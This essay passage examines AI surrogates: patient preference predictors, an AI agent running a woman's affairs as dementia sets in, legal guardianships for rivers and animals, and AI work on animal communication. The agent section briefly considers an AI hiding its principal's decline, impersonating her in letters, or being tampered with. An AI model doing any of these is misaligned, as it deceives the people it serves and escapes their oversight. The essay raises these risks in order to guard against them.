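Marchegiani's example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and would be paralysed for life if she survived. Suppose that a month earlier, in a long conversation about the right to die, she had told a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than such a life. A P4 would correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but its answer would leave out the date, the friend and the seriousness of the conversation. If Alice had never written anything relevant, the P4 would still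 produce an answer, and her family could not tell that it had no basis.

Marchegiani thinks conflicting evidence is the most realistic case. In this example, Alice spent most of her life in a church that forbids withdrawing life support from paralysed people. Recently she confided her doubts to a friend, but she kept repeating the old view to her family because she feared their judgment. Fine-tuning would tend to favour the view that appears most often, so the model would probably represent the views Alice held ten years ago.

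As an alternative, Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever, which searches the person's records and quotes what it finds for and against the treatment, with the date and source of each statement. The person's family and doctors would then weigh the evidence. The quotations could expose private matters, such as an affair or a friend's illness, so an impartial reader bound by confidentiality could review them first.

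Earp and colleagues had answered several related criticisms a month earlier. They argue that whether a P4 falls back on its general training depends on how its makers fine-tune it, and that only experiments will show how serious the problem is. They add that a P4 could give reasons that people can examine. In their hypothetical example, it cites a 1990 email in which John, the patient, wrote that he would never want to live without being able to communicate. More broadly, they argue that the alternative is relatives who guess the patient's wishes wrong about a third of the time, or no relatives at all.

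The reply about reasons is weaker than it looks, because nobody can yet reliably trace a fine-tuned model's answer to a particular message. Someone would still have to find John's email and read it, which is what a retriever does. But Marchegiani's choice between relevant evidence and none leaves out much of what friends rely on. Fifty messages about hating hospitals, loving chess and dreading debt might together support a conclusion that none of them states, and a retriever would leave a tired family to draw it. Current agents can search a person's files, quote passages and offer an inference beside them. That seems better than a retriever or a fine-tuned model alone, provided the family can tell the inference from the quotations.

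No hospital appears to have used an AI surrogate to decide a real patient's treatment. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) found no working clinical prototype. Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, who works on the idea at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, described his project as still "in the conceptual phase" in Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*. He can check a prediction only if the patient survives and can later confirm it. The National University of Singapore is extending its own version as a proof of concept. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* cites the 86.7% agreement but not the nine changes of mind. Patients may be more ready for these predictors than hospitals are. In a survey of 1,169 people cited by Refolo and colleagues,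 78.9% wanted a predictor to play a part if an accident left them unable to decide.

### An agent that keeps running

Helen's agent acts every day, unlike a medical predictor, which responds only when someone asks it a question. The agent has access to her bank account, calendar and letters. Nothing in the software changes when she loses capacity, so it keeps paying the gas bill after she can no longer understand a bank statement.

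Under the common law, an ordinary agent's authority ends when the principal loses capacity. American states created durable powers of attorney so that this authority could continue. Software cannot hold such a power, so Helen's permission to the AI agent is not enough by itself. Her daughter, as attorney, would have to become its principal and answer for what it does. Helen should arrange this early, because a capable AI agent can hide her decline by preventing the unpaid bills, odd letters and empty fridge that often alert families to dementia.

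The agent will often be the first to see signs that Helen is losing capacity, such as the same coat ordered three times. It should tell Helen and a person she has named, but not decide whether she has capacity, because finding that she lacks it would release the agent from her control. Her daughter also has a conflict of interest, since she may inherit whatever the house sells for. A doctor or other trained assessor with no stake in the result should assess Helen's capacity separately for each kind of decision. If she is much clearer in the mornings, the assessor should see her then.

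Helen told the agent to ignore her later objections, and she is now objecting. English law lets people revoke a lasting power of attorney only while they have capacity, so saying "I'm never leaving" would not end her daughter's authority. But when she protests, the agent should pause anything irreversible until someone outside the family has reviewed it, so it would not put the house on the market. It also should not start something new and risky on her word alone, such as sending £5,000 to a man who rang that morning. Dworkin could object that this rule gives a veto to someone who no longer has the autonomy to use one. But the rule only lets her delay a decision, and a few weeks' delay does much less harm than selling her home by mistake.

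Instructions can also go out of date. Helen chose Fairview because it was near her daughter, who may since have moved to another city. Under English law, an advance refusal of treatment does not apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the person did not foresee something that would have affected her decision. An agent could use the same test for other instructions, but only if it knew the reasons behind them. When Helen was 70, her agent should have asked why she wanted Fairview, who could change the plan, and what she would want if she turned out to be happy at home. Dworkin and Dresser disagree on the last question, but Helen could have answered it for her own case. For medical agents, *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (2026) recommends starting from advance directives and surveys of a patient's values, then adapting to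 feedback as circumstances change. Helen's answers should be in plain text that her daughter and any future software can read, because the model she spoke to will no longer be in use.

Her letters need a stricter rule than her bills. The agent has years of her correspondence and could keep writing to her oldest friend in her style, so the friend would believe that Helen was well. Marchegiani makes a similar point about predictors, which can imitate a patient's voice and so make a guess look like her own wish. The agent should sign such letters as itself, or help Helen send two lines of her own.

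On the day of the second gas leak, the agent can order an automatic shut-off valve and book a carer for the evenings. It can then propose a week's trial at Fairview, in a room with a bird table outside the window, and ask the staff to note how Helen takes to it. When her daughter decides, she would have those notes, the instruction Helen gave five years before, and Helen's reasons for giving it.

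## How have legal guardians for rivers and animals worked?

Several countries have appointed guardians to speak for rivers. Unlike Helen, who could tell her AI agent what she wanted while she still had capacity, a river can never instruct or dismiss its guardians. An AI advocate for someone who cannot direct it would work under the same conditions.

### Stone's proposal

The idea comes from the American law professor Christopher Stone, who pointed out in *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972) that corporations, infants and universities cannot speak in court either, and that lawyers speak for them.

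Suppose a mill does $10,000 of damage to a stream each year. Under the common law, only people who owned land downstream could sue, and only over their own losses. If those losses came to $3,000 and cleaner machinery cost more than that, the mill could pay the landowners and go on polluting. None of the money would restock the fish. The landowners might not sue at all, perhaps because they worked at the mill. If they won a court order against the pollution, they could accept money from the mill in return for not enforcing it.

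Stone thought that a stream would hold legal rights only if it could bring a case itself, the court counted the injury to the stream, and the stream received the remedy. He compared two slave-owning societies whose laws both discourage beatings. In the first, a master can sue for the value he loses when someone beats his slave. The slave has a right only in the second, where he can sue for his own pain.

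Under Stone's scheme, an environmental group that saw a stream in danger would ask a court to appoint it as the stream's guardian, much as relatives do for someone with dementia. The guardian could inspect the water, sue polluters and speak at hearings, and the court could replace a guardian with a conflict of interest. Some objected that nobody knows what a stream needs, and Stone replied that he could tell when his lawn needed water. His answer works when the need is obvious, but it is less help when a dam blocks the salmon but has created a lake full of birds.

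He noted a more serious difficulty in a footnote, which was that no human beneficiary would have a selfish reason to watch the guardian closely. He suggested that the state's attorney general supervise the guardian, as with charities.

Later in 1972 the US Supreme Court held that the Sierra Club, an environmental group, could not challenge a planned ski resort in California's Mineral King valley. Justice Douglas dissented, citing Stone, and argued that the valley should be able to sue (Eco Jurisprudence Monitor). The first law to recognise nature's rights came in 2006, when Tamaqua, a Pennsylvania town fighting a plan to dump sewage sludge, declared ecosystems to be "persons" for enforcing civil rights. Pagosa Daily Post's *20th Anniversary of ‘Rights of Nature’* (2026) reports that more than 35 countries now recognise nature's rights "in some way", though their laws differ widely.

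### Personhood, standing and rights

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties, own property and sue in one's own name. Legal standing is the right to bring a particular case before a court. A substantive right is the right at issue in the case, such as a right to restoration after a spill. A company is a legal person, but that does not entitle it to clean water. An environmental group may have standing to defend a forest its members walk in, even though the forest has no rights.

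Some declarations provide none of the three. In *‘Rights of Nature’ and Colorado’s Climate Solutions*, Wockner (2026) celebrates the river resolutions that his organisation helped to pass in several Colorado towns, but accepts that they create no standing in court.

*Does Nature Need Rights?* (Weis and Mullins, 2025) describes two main kinds of law. One gives rights to nature and lets people sue to enforce them. The other makes a particular river or forest a legal person and appoints a guardian for it.

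### Four designs

New Zealand's Whanganui River is the best-known example of a river with a guardian. Whanganui Māori had sought recognition of their relationship with the river since the 1870s. The *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* settled their claims by making the whole river, from the mountains to the sea, a legal person called Te Awa Tupua.

Two people jointly hold Te Pou Tupua, the office that acts for the Whanganui River. The iwi (tribes) with interests in the river nominate one, a government minister nominates the other, and the two sides appoint both together. The office represents neither the Crown nor the iwi, according to the Whanganui Chronicle. The guardians serve three-year terms and administer a NZ$30 million fund for the river's health, according to the NZ Herald. When one of the first guardians stepped down in 2021, the minister and the iwi's trust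 announced her successor together (RNZ's *Crown and iwi appoint new 'face and voice' of Whanganui River*).

The guardians must act in the river's interests and follow four values written into the Act. They hold the formerly Crown-owned parts of the riverbed, which they cannot sell. But nobody needs their consent to take water from the river, dam it or discharge waste into it. A council considering such a plan may treat them as an affected party, and officials must take the river's status into account under many other laws. The Act also left existing permits in place, including those of Genesis Energy, whose power scheme diverts water from the headwaters. Genesis appoints one of the up to 17 members of the river's strategy group.

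The Act also limits the damage a weak guardian can do. A New Zealand council normally disregards a project's effects on any party that has agreed to it, but it must consider every effect on the river even if the river's guardians agree.

In 2016, Colombia's Constitutional Court recognised the Atrato River's rights to protection, conservation, maintenance and restoration, after Afro-descendant and Indigenous communities sued over the destruction caused by mining. The court ordered restoration plans and made the government and the communities joint guardians of the river. Inside Climate News' *Rights of Nature Laws Are Coming Up Against Legal Systems* describes the Cuerpo Colegiado de Guardianes, which the communities set up to represent people across the river basin.

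The Mar Menor is a saltwater lagoon in south-eastern Spain. Fertiliser from nearby farms fed its algae, and large numbers of fish died in 2019 and 2021. Teresa Vicente, a law professor in Murcia, led a petition that gathered more than 600,000 signatures, and in 2022 the Spanish parliament made the lagoon and its basin a legal person. Three bodies share the guardianship: a committee of officials and citizens, a monitoring commission with members from local towns and interest groups, and a panel of scientists. Anyone may also sue in the lagoon's name and recover their costs if they win. The far-right party Vox challenged the law, but Spain's Constitutional Court upheld it in 2024.

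Ecuador has no legal guardian for nature. Its 2008 constitution gives nature, or Pachamama, the right to exist, to regenerate and to be restored, and any person or community may ask the authorities to enforce these rights. But laws of this type usually don't oblige anyone to do so, as Weis and Mullins note, so a forest that no one cares about may have rights but no advocate.

| | Whanganui | Atrato | Mar Menor | Ecuador |
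|---|---|---|---|---|
| What has legal status? | The river, as a legal person | The river, as a subject of rights | The lagoon and its basin, as a legal person | Nature as a whole, as a holder of rights |
| Who speaks for it? | Two guardians in one office | The government and community guardians | Three bodies, or anyone in court | Anyone |
| Who appoints them? | The iwi and a minister, jointly | The government and the communities | Public authorities, civic groups and scientific institutions | Nobody |
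| Who pays? | A fund with a state contribution | Mainly the state; communities do not control the budget | Those who sue, with costs back if they win | Those who sue |
| What can they do? | Hold the riverbed and take part in official decisions | Press agencies to carry out the court's orders | Monitor, advise and sue | Ask a court to stop or repair harm |

A guardianship for two Indian rivers failed within months. In March 2017 the High Court of Uttarakhand, a Himalayan state, declared the Ganges and Yamuna to be legal persons with the status of minors. It named three officials as their guardians, including the state's chief secretary and its top lawyer. The state appealed because it did not see how it could manage rivers that also flow through other states, or who would pay if a flood victim sued the Ganges. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling that July. The High Court had appointed guardians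 who didn't want the job, and it had not settled who would bear the rivers' liabilities, a question the New Zealand Act covers at length.

### Results on the ground

The clearest success is Los Cedros, a cloud forest in Ecuador where a state company held mining permits. The Constitutional Court ruled for the forest in 2021, and two programmes at New York University later studied compliance with the ruling (OpenGlobalRights' *Are Rights of Nature Working?*). Verfassungsblog (2024) reported that mining operations stopped the month after the ruling and that no mining infrastructure remained there. One of the programmes promotes rights for nature, which could bias its findings, but it is easy to check that there is no mine. The company was still exploring for minerals when the court ruled, and stopping a working mine would have been much harder.

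Ecuador's wider record is mixed. The political scientists Craig Kauffman and Pamela Martin examined 13 early lawsuits over nature's rights and found that 10 had succeeded. But campaigners lost their case against Mirador, a huge open-pit copper mine in the Amazon region, and the mine is now operating.

The Atrato's guardians have changed how officials behave more than they have changed the river. *Case study report on rights of rivers in practice* (Rodríguez-Blásquez, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the Atrato with the Turag in Bangladesh, where the Supreme Court recognised every river in the country as a legal person in 2019. Inside Climate News reports that illegal mining is still expanding across the Atrato basin, and that missing funds and poor coordination have slowed implementation of the Colombian court's orders. But a community guardian told the researchers that agencies now come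 to the river and listen instead of deciding "from a desk in Bogotá".

Bangladesh made a government commission the legal guardian of its rivers. Judges later overturned many of the measures that would have given the commission power, and the Turag River is still polluted. Officials have also cleared informal settlements from the banks because they regarded the residents as polluters. Some residents may have cared more about the river than the commission did, but they had no part in its guardianship.

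Nobody seems to have compared the Whanganui's health before and after 2017 with that of similar rivers without guardians. A Yale researcher, Sindoni, is studying how the Act has worked, mainly through people's stories and experiences (Waatea News' *Yale Researcher Explores Global Legacy of Te Awa Tupua*). This could reveal a lot about relationships with the river, but it cannot show whether eel numbers have risen. The Mar Menor will be difficult to assess because Spain is spending hundreds of millions of euros on restoring the lagoon under a separate programme, so cleaner water would not prove that personhood had helped.

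The research as a whole also offers little evidence of what these laws achieve. *Granting legal rights to rivers fails to halt pollution, SEI report warns* (Reissland Lichman, 2026) counts about 40 freshwater systems with legal rights as of 2025. Yet *The making of rights of nature* (Soliev, Pirscher and Schreiber, 2025) reviewed a decade of empirical research to find out how such laws come about, not what they achieve. A guest on Mongabay's *How do rights of nature and legal personhood laws differ* said there was little research on whether such laws slow the loss of species.

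One problem for river guardians is a lack of measurements. Bristol City Council and twelve other English authorities have adopted the Avon Bioregional Charter, which recognises the rights of the River Avon. The charter does not make the river a legal person, but it has led to some practical work. For *Giving rivers a voice*, Dahnoun (2026) joined volunteer "guardians" learning to test a tributary for phosphate beside a sewage outfall. Their trainer said that official monitoring had shrunk over two decades and that the water industry's figures had repeatedly proved inaccurate. The local water company may not finish installing monitors upstream and downstream of its pipes until 2035 or later. A guardian who relied on the company's data would struggle to prove wrongdoing by the company.

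### Elephants and a chimpanzee

Lawyers for animals have mostly tried habeas corpus instead, an old procedure in which a court orders a jailer to justify holding a prisoner. In 2018 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, used it to ask a judge to move Happy, an elephant who had recognised herself in a mirror, from the Bronx Zoo to a sanctuary.

In 2022, New York's highest court voted five to two against granting habeas corpus to Happy, an elephant. The majority held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings, however intelligent an elephant may be. They feared that a ruling for Happy would cast doubt on whether people could keep pets and farm animals, and thought the legislature should decide such questions. They also noted that the group bringing the case wanted Happy moved from one form of confinement to another. Judge Rowan Wilson dissented, arguing that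 judges had once used habeas corpus to free enslaved people whom the law treated as property, so an animal's legal status should not decide the case.

Later cases also failed. California's courts rejected a petition for elephants in Fresno. In January 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court ruled unanimously that five elephants at a zoo in Colorado Springs could not seek habeas corpus, because state law allows only a "person" to do so and that term does not include elephants.

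In 2016, the Argentine judge María Alejandra Mauricio had reached the opposite result in the case of Cecilia, a chimpanzee living alone in a bare enclosure at the Mendoza zoo after her companions died. Mauricio granted habeas corpus, called Cecilia a "non-human legal person" and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil, where she arrived the next year. According to the order, the parties had agreed on the move, which helps explain why the order worked and makes the case weaker evidence of what happens when a zoo resists.

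None of these animals chose her lawyers. The Bronx Zoo argued that a move would distress Happy, while the campaigners thought the zoo was harming her, and Happy could not settle the dispute by dismissing either side. In Ecuador, a woman who had kept a woolly monkey called Estrellita at home for 18 years, most of the monkey's life, went to court to get her back after officials took her to a zoo, where she soon died. In 2022 the Constitutional Court held in the case that nature's rights extend to individual wild animals. It also found that taking Estrellita from the forest had violated her rights.

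### People who speak for species

A few groups have tried giving animals and plants a voice in planning instead of in court. In September 2026, more than 150 people met on a floating platform on the River Spree in Berlin. Atmos' *What Happens When an Otter, a Crab, and a Damselfly* (2026) describes how the organisers assigned each participant a species and an envelope about its life in the river. Six speakers then proposed changes. The "otter" wanted more room for the river to spread over its floodplain, which would also help many other species.

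The practice grew out of the Council of All Beings, an exercise that the activists Joanna Macy and John Seed devised in the 1980s. British officials helped run a version for the River Roding in 2023, and residents, farmers and politicians in Oppdal, Norway, held one in 2026. Tonga is considering a bill with more legal force, which would make whales legal persons represented in court by human guardians.

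These councils address the different needs of the creatures in a river, which a single guardian for "the river" can hide. But a participant's knowledge of water moss comes only from the envelope and what she already knew, so whoever writes the envelopes has a great deal of influence. A language model could play all the species at once and draw on more biology, but it would also produce a confident speech for a species that scientists have barely studied.

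### What critics object to

Smith (2026), in *Rights of Nature*, predicts endless litigation if anyone may sue for nature, and warns that power over economic decisions will pass from accountable lawmakers to specialist lawyers and bureaucrats. Stone's answer to the litigation problem was that if one guardian represents a river and loses, the judgment binds the river, so its supporters cannot sue again under a new name. This applies to the Whanganui but not to Ecuador, where anyone can sue on nature's behalf.

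Elected parliaments passed both the Whanganui and Mar Menor laws, and the Whanganui's guardians cannot veto anyone's use of water. Inside Climate News reports that legislatures in Florida, Idaho, Ohio and Utah have taken steps to block such laws, even where voters strongly supported them. Smith's complaint about democracy has more force against rulings like those in India and Bangladesh, where judges made thousands of miles of river legal persons without asking anyone to vote on it or pay for it.

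Even supporters say lack of money is a problem. The Atrato's community guardians do not control budgets and face "personal risk" in a country where dozens of environmental defenders are killed or threatened each year. In 2026 Colombian legislators introduced a bill for a national framework on river rights, since each recognition so far has covered a single river (International Rivers' *Environmental and social organizations welcome the introduction of Colombia's River Rights Bill*). A dedicated fund like the Whanganui's is better than an annual grant from a ministry that the guardians may need to criticise.

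Legal personhood for rivers also conflicts with Indigenous authority. To many Māori, the Whanganui is an ancestor, and a "legal person" is a European device for running companies and estates. Some critics add that by vesting the riverbed in the river, the Crown avoided returning the bed to the iwi. Weis and Mullins observe that Indigenous nations have often adopted rights of nature with reservations, and that courts tend to turn rights into a contest between a river's interests and everyone else's. They would rather the law impose duties of care and change who has authority over the ecosystem.

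New Zealand's experience partly supports them. The Te Urewera Act of 2014 made a former national park a legal person, but it mattered mainly because it gave the Tūhoe people a leading role in governing their homeland. This authority can also cause disputes within a community. When managers began demolishing old hikers' huts in Te Urewera in 2022, a Tūhoe man, Wharenui Tuna, won a court order halting the work.

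### What an AI advocate could copy

Much of a guardian's work is reading, which an AI advocate could help with. It could go through every permit application in a river's catchment, compare it with the latest measurements of flow and phosphate, and draft an objection before the deadline. It could also fill the gap in Ecuador's design by doing this for streams too small to attract an environmental group. Because software cannot hold a guardian's office, the AI would have to work for human guardians who signed the objections and took responsibility for them.

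Several features of the Whanganui settlement would also suit an AI advocate. Two appointers with different interests could choose the system together, for a fixed term, and give it a written purpose that neither could change alone. A separate fund could pay for it, and an outside auditor could check its records, as New Zealand's Auditor-General does for the river's guardians. The rule about consent matters even more for software. If an AI advocate fails to object to a factory because someone has tampered with the advocate or it has misread a table, the council should still have to consider the harm.

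The Atrato's gains would be much harder to copy with an AI advocate. Officials left Bogotá because people who fish, farm and travel on the river insisted on it and had a court order, whereas an agency can leave a program's messages unread for years. The Whanganui iwi's authority comes from descent and from generations of looking after the river, and the Act requires the guardians to set up ways of reporting to them. They and other people along the river can notice when the guardians do a bad job, because they swim in the water and eat what lives in it. These communities have a selfish reason to watch a river's guardian, which Stone worried nobody would have. If an AI advocate reported to them and they could have it replaced, somebody would be watching it. If a water company supplied the same software free to the local council, the people best placed to spot its mistakes might never see its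 reports.

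## Could an animal ever direct an AI?

The elephants and the chimpanzee whose cases went to court did not choose their lawyers and could not dismiss them. An animal with an AI advocate would be in the same position unless it could tell the AI what to do.

Suppose a horse is too hot under her blanket in a stable run by an AI agent. To direct the agent, she would have to signal that she wants the blanket off, and the agent would have to understand her. She would also have to understand that her signal causes someone to remove it. If a groom brought hay instead, she would need a way to show that this was wrong.

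A horse's sweat gives the AI agent useful evidence, but someone else has decided how the agent responds to it, so the horse is just a beneficiary. She starts to become a principal only when she can use a signal on purpose and object to the result.

| Ability | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Signal a preference | Strong in many species |
| Have the signal understood | Good for choices between things on offer, poor for natural calls |
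| Grasp that the signal changes what happens | Good in great apes, suggestive in some trained animals |
| Correct a wrong response | Good in great apes dealing with people, little elsewhere |

### How machines study animal calls

Many people hope that AI will translate animals' calls. The work starts with recordings, which biologists collect by hanging microphones in forests, sticking tags to whales with suction cups and fitting collars to land animals. *Mixed signals* (Zwilling, 2026) describes an algorithm that detects lions' roars from collar data without any recorded sound, though it can't determine why a lion roared.

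Animals often call at the same time, so researchers have to separate the calls. One method is to mix clean recordings of single animals and train a model to recover the originals. Because the researchers made the mixture, they can check the model's output against the original recordings.

Self-supervised training comes next. A model learns from recordings that nobody has labelled. Researchers hide part of a recording and have the model fill it in, or have it predict the next sound, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. The model learns to represent similar sounds with similar lists of numbers. A biologist can then use fairly few labelled examples to train it to recognise a species or an individual animal.

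A pattern that a model finds may mean nothing to the animals, so researchers test it by playing sounds back to them. In 1980 Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler reported playing recorded alarm calls to vervet monkeys in Kenya when no predator was near. Leopard alarms sent the monkeys up trees, eagle alarms made them look up, and snake alarms made them look down. A good playback test needs comparison calls that differ only in the feature under study, and observers who score the reactions without knowing which call the animals heard.

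### What the models have found

In 2024 Michael Pardo and colleagues trained a model on 469 rumbles from African elephants in Kenya to predict which elephant each call was addressed to. It was right for 27.5% of the calls, compared with about 8% by chance. They then played calls to 17 elephants, who approached faster and answered more readily when the call had been addressed to them. This is good evidence that elephants use something like names. But Pardo's team could not isolate the name within a rumble, so nobody can yet use one to call an elephant.

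Project CETI, a research organisation, studies how sperm whales off Dominica exchange short patterns of clicks called codas. In 2024 Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues analysed 8,719 codas. Biologists had sorted them into 21 types, but Sharma's team found that whales also vary the tempo, stretch the rhythm slightly and sometimes add a click, producing 143 combinations that they use often. If the whales used all 143 equally, a coda could carry up to $\log_2 143 \approx 7.2$ bits of information (one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), compared with $\log_2 21 \approx 4.4$ for the original 21 types. Nobody knows how much of this capacity the whales use, or for what.

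NatureLM-audio, from the non-profit Earth Species Project, lets a user ask questions in English about a recording. When its developers tested it on species missing from its training data, it named about 20% of them correctly, compared with about 0.5% for guessing. Google's DolphinGemma, announced in 2025, has about 400 million parameters (adjustable numbers), small enough to run on a phone. Google trained it on decades of recordings of Atlantic spotted dolphins to predict and generate likely sequences of dolphin sounds. A model could do this very well and still be no help to a dolphin who wanted something, because predicting which whistle usually comes next doesn't show what the whistles are for.

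### The Doctor Dolittle problem

In 2023 the biologists Yossi Yovel and Oded Rechavi described three obstacles to talking with animals, and doubted that AI alone would overcome them. People would have to use the animal's own signals instead of teaching it new ones. They would have to do so in several contexts, not just courtship or alarm. And the animal would have to respond measurably, as it would to its own kind. A robot honeybee that performs the waggle dance, which bees use to direct each other to food, overcomes the first and third obstacles, since some bees fly where it directs them, but it communicates in only one context.

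Yovel's earlier work on Egyptian fruit bats shows why it is hard to establish the context of a call. His group recorded about 15,000 calls and filmed what the bats were doing. An algorithm could then tell whether a squabble was over food, sleeping space, a perch or unwanted mating with about 61% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing. But people had chosen the four categories, and a bat may be communicating something that none of them covers. A more powerful model would find more patterns in the same calls but would still lack the observations needed to interpret them.

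One reply is that the observations are improving, as collars and tags record more of animals' lives. Researchers can also play recorded calls to animals and get responses. In Alaska in 2021, Brenda McCowan and colleagues played a humpback contact call from a boat, and a whale called Twain answered 36 times in about 20 minutes, roughly matching the researchers' timing. However, the researchers did not know what the call meant.

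A better reply, for an AI advocate, is to drop the condition that the signals be the animal's own. The horse in the stable needs a signal that works, and it can be one that people invented. Denise Herzing's Wild Dolphin Project, which supplied DolphinGemma's recordings, has tried this for years. Swimmers carry an underwater computer that plays a made-up whistle for each of several objects, such as a scarf or a piece of seaweed. They pass the objects around in front of the dolphins, hoping that a dolphin will copy a whistle to ask for an object. In 2013 the computer picked up one apparent copy of the seaweed whistle, but nobody seems to have published evidence that dolphins routinely use the whistles to make requests.

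### Asking with doors

Animals can also show what they want without any code. In a choice test, a researcher offers two things and sees which the animal takes. This shows the order of the animal's preferences but not how strong they are, since a hen who prefers wheat to barley may hardly care which she gets. In a demand test, the researcher measures strength by making the animal work for each thing and increasing the work required.

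Georgia Mason, Jonathan Cooper and Clare Clarebrough did this with 16 farmed mink and published the results in *Nature* in 2001. Mink are semi-aquatic, but fur farms keep them in small wire cages without swimming water. Each mink could leave its home cage through doors leading to seven compartments. One held a pool of water, and five others held a raised platform, a second nest, a tunnel, toys or a changing set of new objects. The seventh was empty, to show how hard the mink would work for space alone. The researchers then added weights to the doors.

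Economists describe how demand responds to price by its elasticity:

$$E = \frac{\text{percentage change in visits}}{\text{percentage change in price}}$$

Suppose the weight on a door doubles, a rise of 100%. If visits to the pool fall from 20 a day to 18, the elasticity is −0.1. If visits to the tunnel fall from 20 to 8, it is −0.6. The mink want both when the doors are light, but the pool matters more to them. In the real experiment, the pool ranked first on both elasticity and the greatest weight the mink would push to get in.

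The researchers then shut the mink out of some compartments for a day at a time. Without the pool, the stress hormone cortisol in their urine rose about as much as when they went without food. Losing the second nest or the empty compartment had no such effect. The cortisol measurements are valuable because pushing a door might only show curiosity. A fur farmer could still object that mink that have never swum may not miss it. The experiment did not test this, because all its mink had tried the pool.

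Animals' choices can even provide evidence about their pain. In 2000 T. C. Danbury and colleagues offered broiler chickens two feeds of different colours, one containing a painkiller. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than birds that walked normally, and the lamest ate the most.

An AI agent could run such tests all day, varying the warmth of two perches and recording where each hen sleeps. It would have to keep repeating them, because a hen works much harder to reach a nest shortly before she lays than at other times. But choices are a poor guide when the benefit or harm comes later. A cat will avoid the vet even when it needs treatment, and rats will work for cocaine. Whoever sets up the test also chooses the options. A farmer who has the agent compare two kinds of cage will learn which cage the hens prefer, but not whether they would rather be outside.

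### Boards, buttons and screens

Boards and buttons let an animal ask for something that isn't in front of it. They also carry the risk that discredited facilitated communication, in which helpers unknowingly wrote the messages themselves. The classic animal case is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans had been watching for tiny changes in the questioner's posture and used them as a cue to stop tapping.

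In 2016 Cecilie Mejdell and colleagues reported teaching 23 horses to touch one of three boards with their muzzles to ask for "blanket on", "blanket off" or "no change". All the horses learned within two weeks. In warm sunshine they asked to have their blankets off, and in cold, wet wind most asked to have them on. The trainers had no correct answer to give away, but they could feel the weather too and might have leaned towards a board without noticing. In a stricter version, a machine would present the boards and a groom who had not seen the choice would bring the blanket. Still, the horses changed their answers with the weather, so they seem to have connected each board with what followed.

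The evidence for dogs with sound buttons, which play a recorded word when pressed, is more mixed. In 2024 Amalia Bastos, Federico Rossano and colleagues tested 59 dogs that had learned to use them. The dogs reacted suitably to "play" and "outside", even when a stranger pressed the button, which is evidence that they recognise the words. A separate analysis of presses by 152 dogs over 21 months found that some pairs of buttons came up more often than random pressing would produce. But the owners who logged the presses had also trained the dogs and decided how to respond to each press. A dog may learn only that pressing buttons gets attention, and its owner may then read meaning into the presses.

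Touchscreens make it easier to compare what an animal gets with what it asks for. Ilyena Hirskyj-Douglas and colleagues gave nine pet parrots a tablet to start video calls with. In some sessions the parrots saw a live bird, and in others a recording. They spent almost four times as long on the live calls. Their owners were in the room and helped run the sessions, so this is better evidence of what the parrots enjoyed than of what they understood about the tablet.

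The best evidence that animals understand what a signal does comes from great apes. In a 2025 study by Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye, a bonobo watched as a treat was hidden under one of several cups. The person who would fetch the treat sometimes saw where it was hidden and sometimes did not. The three bonobos tested pointed sooner and more often when the person did not know where it was. In those trials the person could not have revealed the right cup, which gives the test a built-in control for cueing.

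Apes can also correct people. In a study by Erica Cartmill and Richard Byrne (2007), orangutans gestured to a person for a tasty food. They tended to repeat their gestures when the person handed over only half of it, but switched to different gestures when the person handed over the wrong food. An agent that watched for this difference could distinguish a request for more from a sign that it had misunderstood. Nobody appears to have tested whether an orangutan would correct a machine in this way.

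### Gorillas with digital wallets

The best-known attempt to have an AI act for wild animals requires none of this from them. Jonathan Ledgard, a novelist and former Africa correspondent for *The Economist*, thinks that species are dying out partly because they have no money. In *Interspecies Money* (2021), he proposed a central bank that would issue a digital currency to animals, trees and even microbes. A "digital twin", an online identity for the animal, would hold the money, and software and human proxies would express simple preferences on the animal's behalf. A giraffe with $32,000 might pay herders to keep their cattle away from her water hole.

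A small version was tried earlier in South Africa. *Empowering Wildlife Guardians* (2023) describes 27 camera traps that ran for ten months on a game reserve. Each time the software recognised an animal, one penny moved from that species' account to its human guardian, for a total of £185.20. The paper calls the amount arbitrary, and each payment depended on an animal being alive and in view, not on anything the animal wanted.

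Ledgard's start-up, Tehanu, went further in Rwanda's Volcanoes National Park. Brookings' *Interspecies money is here* reports that in August 2024 a family of mountain gorillas received a digital identity and wallet, and Tehanu made mobile payments to nearby residents who could meet the gorillas' needs. Brookings calls this the world's first cross-species payment, overlooking the earlier payments in pennies. The family had 19 members, and three more were born during the pilot (Adastra's *Gorillas with Digital Wallets* (2025)).

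The system has to tell individual gorillas apart. Tehanu's AI lead, Patrick McSharry, told Finextra that it uses their nose prints, which differ between individuals. People also cite an accuracy of 93%, but that figure seems to belong to a different project. It comes from a photo caption in ExplorersWeb's *Startup Uses AI to Give Animals Bank Accounts* about a "Gorilla Tracker" from the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany. The gorilla in the photo has the same name, Bibi, as a female gorilla at Zoo Berlin, where the institute has tested its tracker (Schumann, 2025, *AI zoo project protects gorillas*).

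Wild gorillas are harder to recognise. *GorillaWatch* (Schall, Knöfel and colleagues, 2025) reports the institute's results for western lowland gorillas in the Republic of Congo. A model had to match each face to footage of the same animal from a different day or place, so it could not rely on the background. One of the stronger versions was right 77.6% of the time, on a test set of only 16 gorillas. Mountain gorillas are a different species, and Tehanu does not appear to have published an accuracy figure for its own system. A mistake might not matter much if the whole family shares the money. Tehanu's co-founder Tosca Tindall told Finextra that they had not decided whether the unit should be individuals, species or landscapes.

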